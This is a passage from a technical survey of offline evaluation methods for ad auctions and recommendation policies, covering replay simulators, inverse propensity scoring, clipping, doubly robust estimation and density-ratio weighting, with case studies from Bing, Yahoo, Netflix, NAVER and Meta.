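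They kept one simplifying assumption for speed, that clicks on the ads on a page are independent. Bing's trial of a new policy suggests why this could be risky. The number of ads above the results rose by 4.74%, but clicks rose by only 0.14%. The extra ads may have been poor, or they may have taken clicks from the ads around them. A model that adds up separate click rates would miss the second possibility.

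### Searching for the best forecast

Replay makes it easy to try thousands of settings and keep the one with the best result. Some of that setting's lead may come from chance patterns in the log, as with the reserve of 4 in the three-auction example. Some may also come from errors in the simulator.

Bai and colleagues ran into this problem. For each of several thousand categories of search, they simulated 2,025 settings of the ranking rule on two weeks of logs. Their solution assigned a probability to every setting, and the live system used those probabilities to pick one at random for each search. On its own, the optimizer could put all the weight on the few settings that looked best, so the team added a bonus for spreading the probabilities more evenly and tried four sizes of bonus. Each pair in the table gives the simulated change and then the live one.

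| Size of the bonus | Click rate | Price per click | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.62% / +0.78% | −1.35% / −1.25% | +1.98% / −0.32% |
| 0.0001 | +1.78% / +1.31% | −1.02% / −1.14% | +1.08% / +0.045% |
| 0.01 | +1.53% / +1.35% | −0.79% / −0.89% | +0.84% / +0.378% |
| 1 | +1.24% / +1.13% | −0.65% / −0.73% | +0.501% / +0.241% |

The simulator forecast the largest revenue gain of the four solutions for the one with no bonus, but revenue fell by 0.32% in the live test. The solution with the best live result had only the third-best forecast. The gap between simulated and live revenue shrank steadily as the bonus grew, from 2.30 percentage points to 0.26. Each live test ran on 1% of traffic for at least a day, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the 0.32% loss might be partly noise. Noise would less easily explain the steady narrowing of the gap.

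The price forecasts were off by no more than 0.12 points in all four cases. The click rate forecasts were less accurate, with an error that reached 1.84 points without the bonus. As at Bing, the replay predicted what the auction code determines more reliably than what users do. It was least accurate for the solution that the optimizer had the most freedom to choose, probably because that solution relied most on overestimated clicks.

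An engineer who uses replay to choose among many settings should therefore expect the winner to do worse than its forecast. Replaying the winner on logs from other days would show how much of its lead came from chance patterns. Errors in the click model that are the same every day would remain, so they require a live test.

### When the offline code falls behind

A replay also depends on the offline software still behaving like the live system. Bayir and colleagues call this the biggest challenge in maintaining Genie. Bing's live software has to answer each search quickly, whereas the offline software has to process huge batches of data efficiently. As a result, much of the code around the auction is different. If a programmer changes how the live server prepares the inputs and nobody makes the same change offline, Genie will keep forecasting how the old system would behave.

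Microsoft solved this by moving all the decision rules into one library that both systems run unchanged. Each system has its own outer layer that feeds data to the library. When a programmer changes how the live outer layer calls the library, extra tests run to check that the existing functions still work.

As the auction code changes, it may also stop accepting logs from a few weeks earlier, and most tuning jobs need a recent stretch of history. Bing therefore requires programmers to leave the existing auction logic in place and put new logic in a branch that runs only when a new setting, which the team calls a knob, is on. To replay a search from before the change, Genie leaves the knob off and gets the old behaviour. The drawback is that old branches remain in the code. The approach also cannot supply information that was never recorded, so a new rule that uses, say, the age of an advertiser's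 account will not work on logs that lack it.

Yelp (2026) uses the production code more directly. Its engineers test changes to how the company divides each advertiser's budget between Yelp's own pages and outside sites. The simulator includes the live budgeting and billing code as linked copies of the original repositories. To try a new rule, an engineer writes it on a separate branch of the production code and points the simulator at that branch. If the rule does well, the same code can go into the live system. Yelp says running the code on a wide range of real campaigns has also exposed bugs that ordinary tests would probably have missed.

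Yelp uses machine-learning models, with added random variation, to predict impressions, clicks and enquiries, because these depend on users and partner networks that shared code can't reproduce. It uses the same models for every candidate, but as in the example of the 100,000 pages, the comparison is fair only if the models' errors affect all the candidates about equally. Yelp uses the results to filter candidates and makes the final decision with A/B tests, which take a month because most of its advertisers set monthly budgets.

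Shared code also doesn't help when later stages change the choice of ad without recording it. Malmir and colleagues, including Genie's lead author, worked on this problem at Meta in 2026.

### Simulators without a live system behind them

Most researchers have no access to a company's auction code or logs. Several simulators published in 2026 are meant for them, mainly to train and compare software that bids for advertisers. These simulators generate much of the market artificially, so the evidence for their accuracy differs from the evidence for replays of recorded auctions.

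*AIGB-R1* (2026) introduces a simulator called AuctionNetEnv, based on AuctionNet, a public auction dataset. Each run represents one bidding period, usually a day, with about 500,000 chances to show an ad. The program under test bids against algorithms from earlier research. To check the simulator, the team replayed complete sequences of recorded bids and compared the results with the data at each step. The correlation was 0.912 for purchases and other conversions, and 0.924 for the lowest bid that would have won.

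A high correlation means that simulated and recorded values rise and fall together, but it does not show that they are the same size or vary by the same amount. Winning bids were 5% lower on average in the simulator than in the data, and their standard deviation was 17% lower. These differences make it too easy to win with a high bid. If winning bids followed a normal distribution, which is only roughly true, a bid of 0.12 would win about 85% of the auctions in the data and 93% in the simulator. A bidding program trained in the simulator might therefore learn to bid too little for the ad slots worth most to the advertiser. The comparison uses the AuctionNet data, so it gives no direct evidence about a live market.

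*PlatformBid* (2026) studies bidding from the perspective of a company that runs the whole market rather than a single bidder. Its benchmark lets researchers deploy bidding software for many advertisers at once. This matters because a program that does well when only one advertiser uses it may do worse when its rivals use it too.

Winning one auction also changes the value of the next, an effect that *DynamAuction* (Patard, Pla and colleagues, 2026) models and simpler simulators leave out. People are usually less likely to respond to a banner the second or third time they see it within an hour. If a new policy showed the same ad to the same person more often than the old one did, a replay that handles each page separately would miss this drop in response unless its response model accounted for what the person had already seen. DynamAuction lets researchers set how quickly the effect builds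 up and fades, and how long a purchase takes to follow an ad. It can show which bidding methods perform well under those conditions, but researchers would have to measure the effects on real users before using it to forecast a company's revenue.

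## Correcting for what the old policy chose to show

A click model trained on a log learns only from the ads that the old policy chose to show. Suppose a log holds 1,000 impressions, or times a page showed an ad. The old policy showed ad A 900 times and got 45 clicks (5%), and showed ad B 100 times and got 8 clicks (8%). The operator wants to know what would happen if it always showed B.

The answer depends on how the old policy picked the 100 visitors who saw B. If it picked them at random, they resemble everyone else, and the estimate for "always B" is 8%. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100), or about 2.7 percentage points. With an error that large, we can't be sure that B beats A, but a log 100 times as long would cut it to 0.27 points.

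Now suppose the old policy showed B only to keen visitors, who make up a tenth of the audience. The log then shows that keen visitors click on B 8% of the time, but it has no data on how the other 90% would respond to B. If the others would click on it 2% of the time, "always B" would get 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%, about half of what the site gets now. A longer log would only measure the 8% more precisely. The operator can't detect this problem, called logging bias, from the click counts.

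*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) proves with a small example that a log can be inadequate for evaluating a new policy even if the old policy showed every ad often. In an ad version of the example, half the visitors come in the morning and half in the evening. The old policy shows A to morning visitors, who never click on it, and B to evening visitors, who always do. The candidate policy swaps the two ads. After the swap, it's possible that nobody would click or that everybody would. The old policy's log is the same in both cases, so no method can tell from it whether the candidate's click rate is 0% or 100%.

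They also proved that such a log is usable if the old policy ignored who the visitor was, even if it followed a fixed rotation with no randomness. A company that has switched between several complete ad policies over time, for reasons unrelated to the visitors, can therefore estimate the value of a new policy that picks, for each visitor, one of the ads those old policies would have shown.

### Keeping only the events where the policies agree

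Yahoo avoided logging bias by showing some front-page visitors a story picked at random from the twenty or so available. Li and colleagues go through the log of those visits in order. For each visit, they give the candidate policy the information about the visitor and see which story it picks. If it picks the story the visitor saw, they keep the visit and count any click; otherwise they discard it. The estimated click rate is the number of clicks counted divided by the number of visits kept.

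If each of K stories was equally likely to appear, the chance of a match is 1/K for every visitor, whatever the candidate picks. The kept events are therefore a random sample of all visitors, each paired with the story the candidate would have shown. A live test of the candidate would produce the same kind of sample, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many possible logs.

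The method discards most of the data. With K actions to choose from, keeping T events takes a log of about K × T events, so Yahoo's 40 million random visits shrink to about 2 million. Doubling the number of actions doubles the log needed for the same accuracy. This is practical with twenty stories but not with whole pages of ads, because, as Langford and colleagues point out, a candidate will very rarely pick exactly the set of ads in the log.

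For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed everyone in another group of visitors the story with the highest estimated click rate, updating the estimates every five minutes. Li and colleagues used the random log from the same days to estimate the click rate of this policy. Their estimates were very close to the live click rate on each day, and also for individual stories with more than 20,000 live views.

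Live visitors kept seeing the same winning story and probably became less likely to click on it each time, whereas visitors in the random group usually saw a different story on each visit. The researchers adjusted for this by counting a run of views of the same story by one person as a single view.

The unbiasedness proof did not guarantee this result, because it assumes a fixed set of stories and a complete record of how the system chose them. Yahoo's stories changed over time, and unlogged business rules sometimes forced a story onto the page. In a further test of three policies that updated themselves from clicks, Li and colleagues tried to cancel out these rules' effect. They divided each policy's offline click rate by its live rate for each day, then compared the ratios between policies. If the rules affected every policy equally, a line fitted to the ratios would have a slope of about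 1.

The slope was 1.019 for two simple policies over 16 days, and 1.113 for the simplest policy and a personalised one over 18 days. The researchers conclude that the method compares policies reliably. But a slope of 1.113 suggests that the offline figures overstated one policy's performance by around 11% relative to the other's, so an operator shouldn't use them to choose between policies whose click rates differ by a few percent.

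### Weighting each event by its propensity

Matching gives the wrong answer if the logging policy chose at random but favoured some actions. Suppose it showed A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%, regardless of the visitor. These probabilities are called *propensities*. The candidate policy shows B to the 10% of visitors who are keen and A to the rest. Keen visitors click on B 20% of the time and the others click on A 4% of the time, so the candidate's true click rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%.

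| Visitors | In the log | Matching events | Clicks on those | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen, candidate shows B | 100 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Others, candidate shows A | 900 | 810 | 32.4 | 1.11 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 34.4 | | 56 |

Plain matching gives 34.4 / 820 = 4.2%, which is too low because keen visitors are only 1.2% of the kept events. To correct this, the operator weights each event by 1 divided by its propensity. Each keen visitor who happened to see B counts 1/0.1 = 10 times, which makes up for the nine who saw A. The weighted total is 56 clicks for 1,000 visitors, or 5.6%.

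This is *inverse propensity scoring*, and the importance sampling that Microsoft compared with Genie is the same technique. Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a for visitor x, and let π(a|x) be the same probability for the candidate. If r is the recorded outcome, the estimate over n events is

(1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r

The lecture notes by Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, show why this is unbiased. Let v(x, a) be the average outcome of action a for visitor x. The log contains that action with probability μ(a|x), so the expected contribution of the visitor is

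Σ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · v(x, a) = Σ π(a|x) · v(x, a)

with both sums running over the actions. The logging probabilities cancel and leave the candidate's expected outcome.

The cancellation works only if μ is above zero for every action the candidate might take. *Overlap* is the extent to which the log contains the candidate's actions in the same situations. If the candidate would show 5% of visitors an ad that they had no chance of seeing under the old policy, the estimated click rate could be off by up to 5 percentage points, no matter how long the log is.

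The operator also has to record the propensities when the system makes its choices, because estimating them afterwards adds another source of error. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this when choosing the artwork for a film or series. A randomised policy serves a small share of traffic and logs its exact propensities. The team uses inverse propensity scoring as its main offline measure and considers exact logging the most important reason that its offline results track live ones.

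Netflix tested three new versions of its artwork model. The version with the best offline score for each of the five artwork formats was also the only one with a significant gain in A/B tests. It gained 5.7% offline for one format, but only 0.127% live, on an overall measure of how well members discover things to watch. Another version gained 2.2% offline for one format but had no significant live effect. Netflix could have used the offline scores to choose the right version, but not to predict how much the overall measure would improve.

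### When a few events dominate the estimate

Inverse propensity scoring can be right on average and still be far off for a particular log. Suppose a log covers 10,000 visitors, and the candidate policy always shows B. The old policy showed B with a probability of 10% to 9,900 visitors and 0.1% to the other 100. Everyone clicks on B 8% of the time. When a visitor in the small group is shown B, that event gets a weight of 1,000, so a single click adds 10 percentage points to the estimate (1,000 / 10,000). This happens in just under 1% of logs. In the rest, the group adds nothing, although it should add 0.08 points.

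*Clipping* limits the damage by capping the weights. Bottou and colleagues drop every event whose weight reaches a ceiling, which they set at the fifth-largest weight in the log. If the operator in the example sets the ceiling at 100, the small group contributes nothing and the 10-point jumps disappear. The estimate is now 0.08 points too low on average. Whatever the group's click rate, the loss could not exceed 1 point, because the group is 1% of the visitors. Other versions reduce large weights to the ceiling or use a response model's predictions for the events that have them.

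Clipping adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance. A lower ceiling on the weights makes the estimate steadier but ignores more of the cases where the candidate differs from the old policy, and those may be the cases the operator built the candidate to handle.

*Effective sample size* is a way to see how much information is left after weighting. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

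(Σw)² / Σw²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of events. In the table above, 810 events have a weight of 1.11 each and ten have a weight of 10 each. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,000 = 500. The 820 matching events give about as precise an estimate as 500 equally weighted ones would. A candidate that always shows B would use 100 events with a weight of 10 each, so its effective sample size would be 100.

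The effective sample size can be high even when the estimate is poor, because it is calculated only from the weights that occurred in the log. In most logs of 10,000 visitors, B never appears to anyone in the small group. The effective sample size is then about 990, even though the estimate leaves that group out.

The average weight gives a better warning. If the propensities are right and the log covers everything the candidate would do, the average should be 1 for any candidate, with discarded events counted as zero. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues ran this check on 103 million banner ads from the advertising company Criteo in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016). Each banner held between one and six products, which the logging policy chose partly at random. A banner's propensity is the probabilities of its picks multiplied together, so it falls quickly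 as the banner gets larger. The average inverse propensity was 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for those with six.

The weights should average 1. For a candidate that picks products uniformly at random, they averaged 0.98 on one-product banners but 0.37 on five-product banners, because most of what the candidate would show on the larger banners was too rare to turn up in the log. The confidence intervals weren't reliable either, since the 99% interval around 0.37 ran from about 0.26 to 0.49 and excluded 1.

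A common correction, called *self-normalising*, is to divide the estimate by the average weight. This helps when chance shows an ad more or less often than expected. If B had received 120 impressions instead of the expected 100 in the log of 1,000, and 10 clicks, inverse propensity scoring would estimate 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 10% for "always B". The average weight would be 1.2, and dividing by it gives 8.3%, the share of B's impressions that were clicked. Self-normalising can't make up for outcomes missing from the log, though. On Criteo's five-product banners, it changed the estimated click rate from 0.59% to 1.57%, and the log can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth. Lefortier and colleagues used only the one-product banners for their main comparison of methods.

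### Combining the weights with a response model

A response model has the opposite weakness. It can predict a click for any ad without large weights, but its errors don't shrink as the log grows if it is the wrong kind of model. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two methods. Their *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted events only to correct it. For a candidate that picks one action π(x) for each visitor, it is

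(1/n) Σ [ r̂(x, π(x)) + w · (r − r̂(x, a)) ]

where r̂ is the model's prediction and w is the event's weight, which is zero if the candidate would have done something else.

Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 7% for B. In the original log, B got 8 clicks in 100 impressions, one more than predicted. The extra click counts ten times, which adds 10 / 1,000 = 1 percentage point and brings the estimate to 8%. In the unlucky log, B got 10 clicks in 120 impressions, 1.6 more than the predicted 8.4. This adds 1.6 points and brings the estimate to 8.6%, compared with 10% from inverse propensity scoring.

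The estimator is called doubly robust because its bias depends on the product of two errors, one in the model and one in the recorded propensities, so the bias is zero if either is exactly right. Suppose the true value is 8%, the model is 1 point too high and the propensities are 10% off. The bias is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 points. The model alone would be off by 1 point, and inverse propensity scoring alone by 10% of 8%, or 0.8 points.

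Dudík and colleagues tested the estimator on logs they made from nine public classification datasets. For each example, they revealed the outcome of one randomly chosen label, and they kept the full answers to calculate a classifier's true error rate. The table gives each estimate's typical error, in percentage points, for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Response model alone | Inverse propensity scoring | Doubly robust |
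|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 214 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 14.2 |
| letter | 20,000 | 21.3 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| pendigits | 10,992 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The response model was poor, but with only 214 examples it still beat inverse propensity scoring, which had too few matching events. With thousands of examples, the response model was far worse than inverse propensity scoring. The doubly robust estimate was the best or nearly the best in each case. In another test, on visits to Yahoo by about 3.9 million browsers, its typical error was on average 13.6% lower than that of inverse propensity scoring.

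The gain may be smaller for rare outcomes such as clicks, because even a perfect model can't predict which individuals will click. In the example with "always B", the doubly robust method lowers the standard error only from 2.8 points to 2.7. The operator also has to build the model, and should fit it on a part of the log not used for the estimate. If the log contains no cases of an action, the method can't correct the model's prediction for that action and uses it as the estimate.

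An ad company can use a whole auction replay as the response model. Bottou and colleagues suggest rerunning the auction, predicting the clicks with a click model, and then correcting the forecast with the weighted errors from randomised traffic. If the randomised log had included enough of the new ads, this could have caught the mistake in the earlier 100,000-page example, where a click model overrated those ads and the replay forecast a gain instead of a 1% loss.

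### Bing's randomised reserve prices

In the largest test of reweighting that they describe, Bottou and colleagues asked how Bing would have performed if it had multiplied all the reserve prices for the positions above the search results by some constant. They changed the ad system so that it drew a random multiplier m for each page:

m = ρ · exp(−σ²/2 + σε)

Here ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution, ρ is the average multiplier, and σ controls the spread. The multipliers follow a log-normal distribution, so they are always positive. With ρ = 1 and σ = 0.3, the average reserve stayed the same, and about 95% of the multipliers were between 0.52 and 1.74. The team collected 22 million search pages over five weeks. Each page got its own multiplier regardless of who was searching, consistent with the assumption that pages don't affect one another.

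To estimate the effect of a different average multiplier, they weighted each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. For an 18% cut in reserves, the average multiplier, ρ, becomes 0.82. A page with a multiplier of 0.8 then gets a weight of 1.19, and a page with a multiplier of 1.2 gets 0.49. The effective sample size for this cut is about 65% of the log, or 14 million pages. For halving the reserves, it would be about 0.5%, or just over 100,000 pages.

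The team estimated the change in ads above the results, clicks and revenue per page for a range of multipliers. During the same five weeks, they ran a second, equally large group of pages with reserves about 18% lower. The live results for all three metrics closely matched the estimates. Revenue had the widest margins of error because a few very competitive searches have high prices.

This is strong evidence for the method because the researchers compared the estimates with a real intervention on the same dates. But they tested only one change, and it was well inside the range that the random multipliers covered. The comparison doesn't show that the estimates would hold at the edges of that range.

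### Too little data or too little exploration

Bottou and colleagues report two confidence intervals for each estimate, because an operator should respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty.

The *outer interval* measures the uncertainty in the clipped estimate that comes from having a limited number of pages. It shrinks as the log grows, so if it is wide, the operator can run the same experiment for longer.

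The *inner interval* measures the uncertainty from situations that the log hardly covers. Let Y be the clipped estimate, W the average clipped weight, and M the largest possible outcome on a page. Leaving sampling noise aside, the true value lies between

Y and Y + M(1 − W)

In the example with 10,000 visitors, clipping removes a group that makes up 1% of them, so W is about 0.99. Each visitor can click at most once, so M = 1 and the interval is 1 percentage point wide. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow it. The operator has to change the experiment so that the old policy shows B to the small group more often.

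In the Bing experiment, the inner intervals widened sharply once the new reserves left the explored range. People see the ads on a page but not the reserve price, and many different multipliers would have produced the same ads. The team used this to extend the usable range without collecting more data. Suppose the ads on a page had a 22% chance of appearing under the old distribution of multipliers and would have a 34% chance under the new one. The page's weight is then 34/22, or about 1.5, whichever multiplier it got. These weights vary less, and the inner intervals for ads and clicks became much narrower. Like replay, the calculation requires the auction code, because the operator has to know which multipliers lead to which ads.

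The two intervals also help an operator search for the best setting. The setting with the highest plain estimate may be one that the log hardly covers and that ranks first because of a few heavily weighted pages. Bottou and colleagues instead pick the setting with the highest clipped estimate, which counts the unexplored part as zero. A setting with a high upper limit but a low clipped estimate is a good candidate for the next experiment.

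An operator can use the same log of 22 million pages to estimate the effects of many different changes, such as raising reserves only for certain searches or using a wider or narrower spread of multipliers. Varying more parts of the system at once requires much more data, because each additional random choice makes any particular combination rarer.

### Candidates that learn as they run

So far the candidate has been a fixed rule, but many news and ad systems keep learning from the clicks they get, and matching slows this learning down. Suppose 100,000 people visit while a story is on the front page, with twenty stories to choose from. A live system would learn from all 100,000 results, while a replayed candidate learns only from the 5,000 or so events where its choice matches the log. The stories still come and go at the original pace. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline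 evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, compare this to time passing K times too fast, where K is the number of choices, here twenty.

A longer log doesn't help, because the additional visits involve different stories. The problem also biases comparisons towards simple methods that learn quickly and against better ones that need more data. Nicol and colleagues think this is the most likely reason that a method that ignored all information about the visitor won a competition based on replays of Yahoo's log. Li and colleagues' live comparison of self-updating policies probably avoided the problem, because those policies learned from the same randomly served traffic both live and in the replay.

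Nicol and colleagues propose drawing events from the log repeatedly, with replacement, until the log is K times as long. The candidate then gets about as many matches as it would have had visits in a live test. They add small random changes to the visitor data so that the candidate can't memorise the repeated events, and they average the results over many such logs. On stretches of Yahoo's log with a fixed set of stories, this method was more accurate than plain matching. They had no live results to compare with, so they treated replays of the full stretches as the truth and tested both methods on smaller samples. The method assumes that people's tastes stay the same within each stretch, and short stretches leave little data to draw from.

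*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) combines a response model with a way of selecting events that discards fewer of them. This introduces a small bias that the operator can control.

No method works for every learning system. Li and colleagues describe one that uses its first visitor to choose between a story that everyone clicks on and a story that no one clicks on, then shows that story to every visitor. Its average click rate is 50%, but any single replay gives 0% or 100%. Real systems are usually more stable. When the researchers replayed three common learning methods 100 times on random halves of a day's log, the standard deviation of each method's click rate was at most about 2.4% of its average, though one run came out about 8% below the average. Agarwal and Kakade note that operators often end up testing learning systems live.

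### What randomisation costs

Every method in this section relies on choices that did not depend on the visitor in unknown ways. The usual way to get such choices is to randomise live traffic, which means deliberately showing some people something other than the system's best guess. If the best story has a click rate of 6% and the average story 4%, a site that shows randomly chosen stories to 2% of its visitors loses about 0.7% of its clicks.

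Randomising does more harm when the worst choices are very bad. Yahoo's editors had already picked every story in the pool, so a random one was still reasonable. Lefortier and colleagues say Criteo could also randomise the products in a banner with little harm, whereas randomising web search results does much more. Some choices aren't worth exploring at all. Bottou and colleagues give the example of ad policies known to attract fraud.

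Bing limited the effect of randomisation by varying its reserves around their normal level rather than across the whole possible range. The researchers measured this effect by comparison with a third group of pages without randomisation. The random multipliers caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of ads above the search results, possibly because 56% of the multipliers drawn were below 1. The differences in clicks and revenue were not significant.

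In return, the operator gets a log it can use to evaluate many candidates, but each estimate is less accurate than a live test of that candidate. According to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026), companies therefore typically use offline estimates to screen candidates and A/B tests to make the final choice.

Recent work uses the same weights so that live tests need less traffic. When the old and new policies would show the same ad on a page, the page's outcome only adds noise to the estimated difference between them. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses such similarities to make an A/B test's estimate more precise. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) designs the logging policy itself to compare two particular policies, giving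 no weight to actions that both would take with the same probability. However, the operator has to choose the candidate before collecting the data, and the resulting log may cover very little of what a later candidate would do.

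## Logs with no recorded probabilities and few comparable cases

Netflix can reweight its artwork logs because it randomises a small share of its traffic and records the probability of each choice. Large ad systems often do neither. An auction gives the slot to the ad with the highest score, so that ad has a propensity of 1 and all others have 0.

In *Breaking Determinism*, Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025) work out how this affects inverse propensity scoring. A logged ad gets a weight of 1 if the candidate policy would also have picked it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the old policy got 50 clicks on 1,000 pages, and the candidate picks the same ad on 800 of those pages, which account for 40 of the clicks. The candidate's estimated click rate is 40 / 1,000 = 4%, against 5% for the old policy. Its ads on the other 200 pages might have got 30 clicks, for a true rate of 7%, but the log has no record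 of them. The estimate can never exceed the old policy's result, so no candidate can look like an improvement. Self-normalising divides by the 800 matching pages instead and gives 40 / 800 = 5%, but this is only the click rate on the pages where the ad stayed the same.

The ranking model also doesn't make the final choice of ad. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Ads Ranking Models through Domain Adaptation* (Radwan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) lists other parts of Meta's system that affect which ad a person sees: the auction, the selection of ads and ordinary posts, the publisher's rules and the app on the person's device. A correct propensity would have to account for all of them.

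An operator can estimate the missing probabilities from the log, and *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) analyses a method that does this. The method still needs overlap, so it can't help with ads that the logged system had no chance of showing.

### Using the competition as a source of randomness

Yeom and colleagues, at the South Korean company NAVER, noticed that even under fixed auction rules, whether an ad with a given score wins depends on how strong its competitors are. They sort scores into narrow ranges and use the log to estimate the probability that the best competing score falls in a given range, given that it is not below that range. They use this probability in place of the propensity. If it is 0.1 at a logged ad's old score and 0.2 at the score the new model gives it, that ad's result counts twice. They also cap the largest weights and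 self-normalise.

They compared the forecasts with a two-week A/B test of two click-prediction models. The method correctly predicted which model would have the higher click rate on 13 of 14 days. A simpler version, which assumed a standard shape for the distribution of competing scores, was right on 11 days.

The method also correctly predicted the direction of change for all six candidates in a simulated market, but this was an easy test because all six had click rates 35% to 42% above the logging policy's. The correlation between their estimated and true gains was −0.11, so the estimates didn't help in choosing the best one. Several of the true differences were too small to be statistically significant.

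The stand-in probability depends only on the score, so the method assumes that an ad would have had a similar audience in the auctions it won and the auctions it lost. If an ad wins mainly when keen shoppers are searching, logging bias returns. NAVER still uses the method to decide which models get an A/B test, and it has held one back because of a low forecast. This saves a test, but without the test nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

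### A classifier instead of propensities

Malmir and colleagues avoid propensities by comparing the impressions that each policy produces. They run each candidate policy on the same logged requests and collect the ads it would show. Then they train a classifier to estimate which policy produced a given pairing of person and ad.

Let q(0|z) be the classifier's probability that impression z came from the log, and q(j|z) its probability that z came from candidate j. Each policy contributes equally many impressions, so the ratio

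q(j|z) / q(0|z)

estimates how much more common the impression would be under candidate j than under the old policy. This is called a *density ratio*, and it can replace the ratio of propensities. Suppose there are two candidates, and the classifier gives an impression a 20% chance of coming from the log, 50% from the first candidate and 30% from the second. The density ratios are 2.5 and 1.5.

The researchers use the average ratio, here 2, as the impression's weight in training a response model. An impression with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% would get a weight of 0.5. Training therefore gives the most weight to the kinds of impression that the candidates would produce more often. The researchers then replay each candidate and average the model's predicted click rates for the ads that candidate picks.

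All the candidates share one response model. An operator could instead train a separate model for each candidate, weighted towards that candidate alone, but the models would then make different errors, which are less likely to cancel out when the candidates are compared.

The method still depends on an accurate simulator. If a later stage filtered the logged ads and the replay omits that stage, the classifier may detect differences caused by the missing filter rather than by the change in policy. Replaying the old policy would reveal this problem, because the classifier should be unable to distinguish the replayed impressions from the logged ones if the simulator is accurate.

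### The error bound

Malmir and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the forecast for a candidate can be. With high probability,

|V̂ − V| ≤ E + Rμ + R√(log(2N/δ) / 2m)

where V is the candidate's true value, such as its click rate, and V̂ is the forecast. The three terms on the right are:

- E, the response model's error on impressions that the log covers reasonably well.
- Rμ, the largest possible outcome R (1 for a click) times μ, the share of the candidate's impressions that the log barely covers. The paper calls these *cold-start* impressions.
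- The sampling error from replaying only m requests, where N is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted risk that this term is too small.

With five candidates and δ = 5%, the sampling term is 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 requests and 0.16 points for a million. More training data also reduces E if the response model is flexible enough and the weights are accurate. But a longer log of the same kind doesn't reduce μ, which depends only on how the policies differ. The response model's predictions for the impressions counted in μ are guesses, so if μ is 3%, the forecast could be up to 3 points off.

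An impression counts as barely covered if its chance of having come from the log is below a threshold τ, which was 0.1 in the experiments. Lowering τ makes μ smaller, but E then includes impressions that are up to 1/τ times as common under the candidate as in the log, so a small average error on the log can become a large one for the candidate.

"Barely covered" may be too strong for some of these impressions. With six candidates, the classifier divides its probability among seven policies, including the old one, so an impression equally common under all of them would get a 14% probability of coming from the log. That probability falls below 10% once the candidates show the impression, on average, more than 1.5 times as often as the old policy did. A log of millions of impressions could contain many such cases.

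### When to send candidates to an A/B test

An operator that launches the candidate with the best forecast can lose at most twice the largest forecast error. In the worst case, the forecast for the chosen candidate is too high by that amount and the forecast for the best one is too low by the same amount. With enough data to make the other two terms negligible, only the barely covered share remains. Malmir and colleagues therefore propose trusting the offline choice if

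2R × (largest μ among the candidates) ≤ Δ

where Δ is the loss the operator is willing to risk. Otherwise, the whole set of candidates goes to an A/B test.

This rule is safe but very strict. If an operator is willing to risk 0.1 percentage points of click rate, a candidate can have at most 0.05% of its impressions in the barely covered region. In the group of simulations with the most overlap, candidates averaged about 12%, so the rule would have sent nearly all of them to a live test. Yet the weighted response model picked the best candidate 98% of the time. The bound assumes that the model could be completely wrong wherever coverage is thin, but in practice it can often predict reasonably well from similar impressions.

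The operator also has to estimate μ with the classifier, and in the simulations these estimates were off by 16 percentage points on average. The researchers have not tested the rule on live decisions.

### Picking the best of six simulated policies

The simulation used 10,000 invented users and 1,000 invented ads, with a known click rate for every pairing. Most of the 350 trials had six candidates, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. The table shows how often each method picked the best candidate. All the weights came from the classifier, including those for inverse propensity scoring.

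| Method | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Response model, unweighted | 67% | 87% | 96% |
| Response model, weighted towards all candidates | 81% | 91% | 98% |
| Separate weighted model for each candidate | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| Doubly robust, unweighted model | 82% | 93% | 100% |
| Doubly robust, weighted model | 90% | 95% | 99% |
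| *Estimated share of impressions barely covered* | *43%* | *25%* | *12%* |

Weighting helped most where overlap was low. There it also cut the average error in the forecast click rates from 7.2% to 2.7%. Where overlap was high, the unweighted model was already good, and weighting raised the error slightly, from 1.6% to 1.9%.

These trials were easier than trials on real ad data in two ways. The researchers aimed for candidates about 5% apart in value, and the log recorded each impression's exact click rate instead of whether the viewer clicked.

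The weights are only as good as the information the classifier gets. When the team hid two of the three ad features from it, the accuracy of inverse propensity scoring fell from 62% to 33% across all trials, and that of the weighted response model fell from 90% to 83%. The estimated effective sample size rose from 59% of the log to 81%, which would normally suggest better overlap. Here it rose because the classifier had too little information to distinguish the policies as well and so gave more even weights, even though the policies were no more alike than before.

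### Five live candidates at Meta

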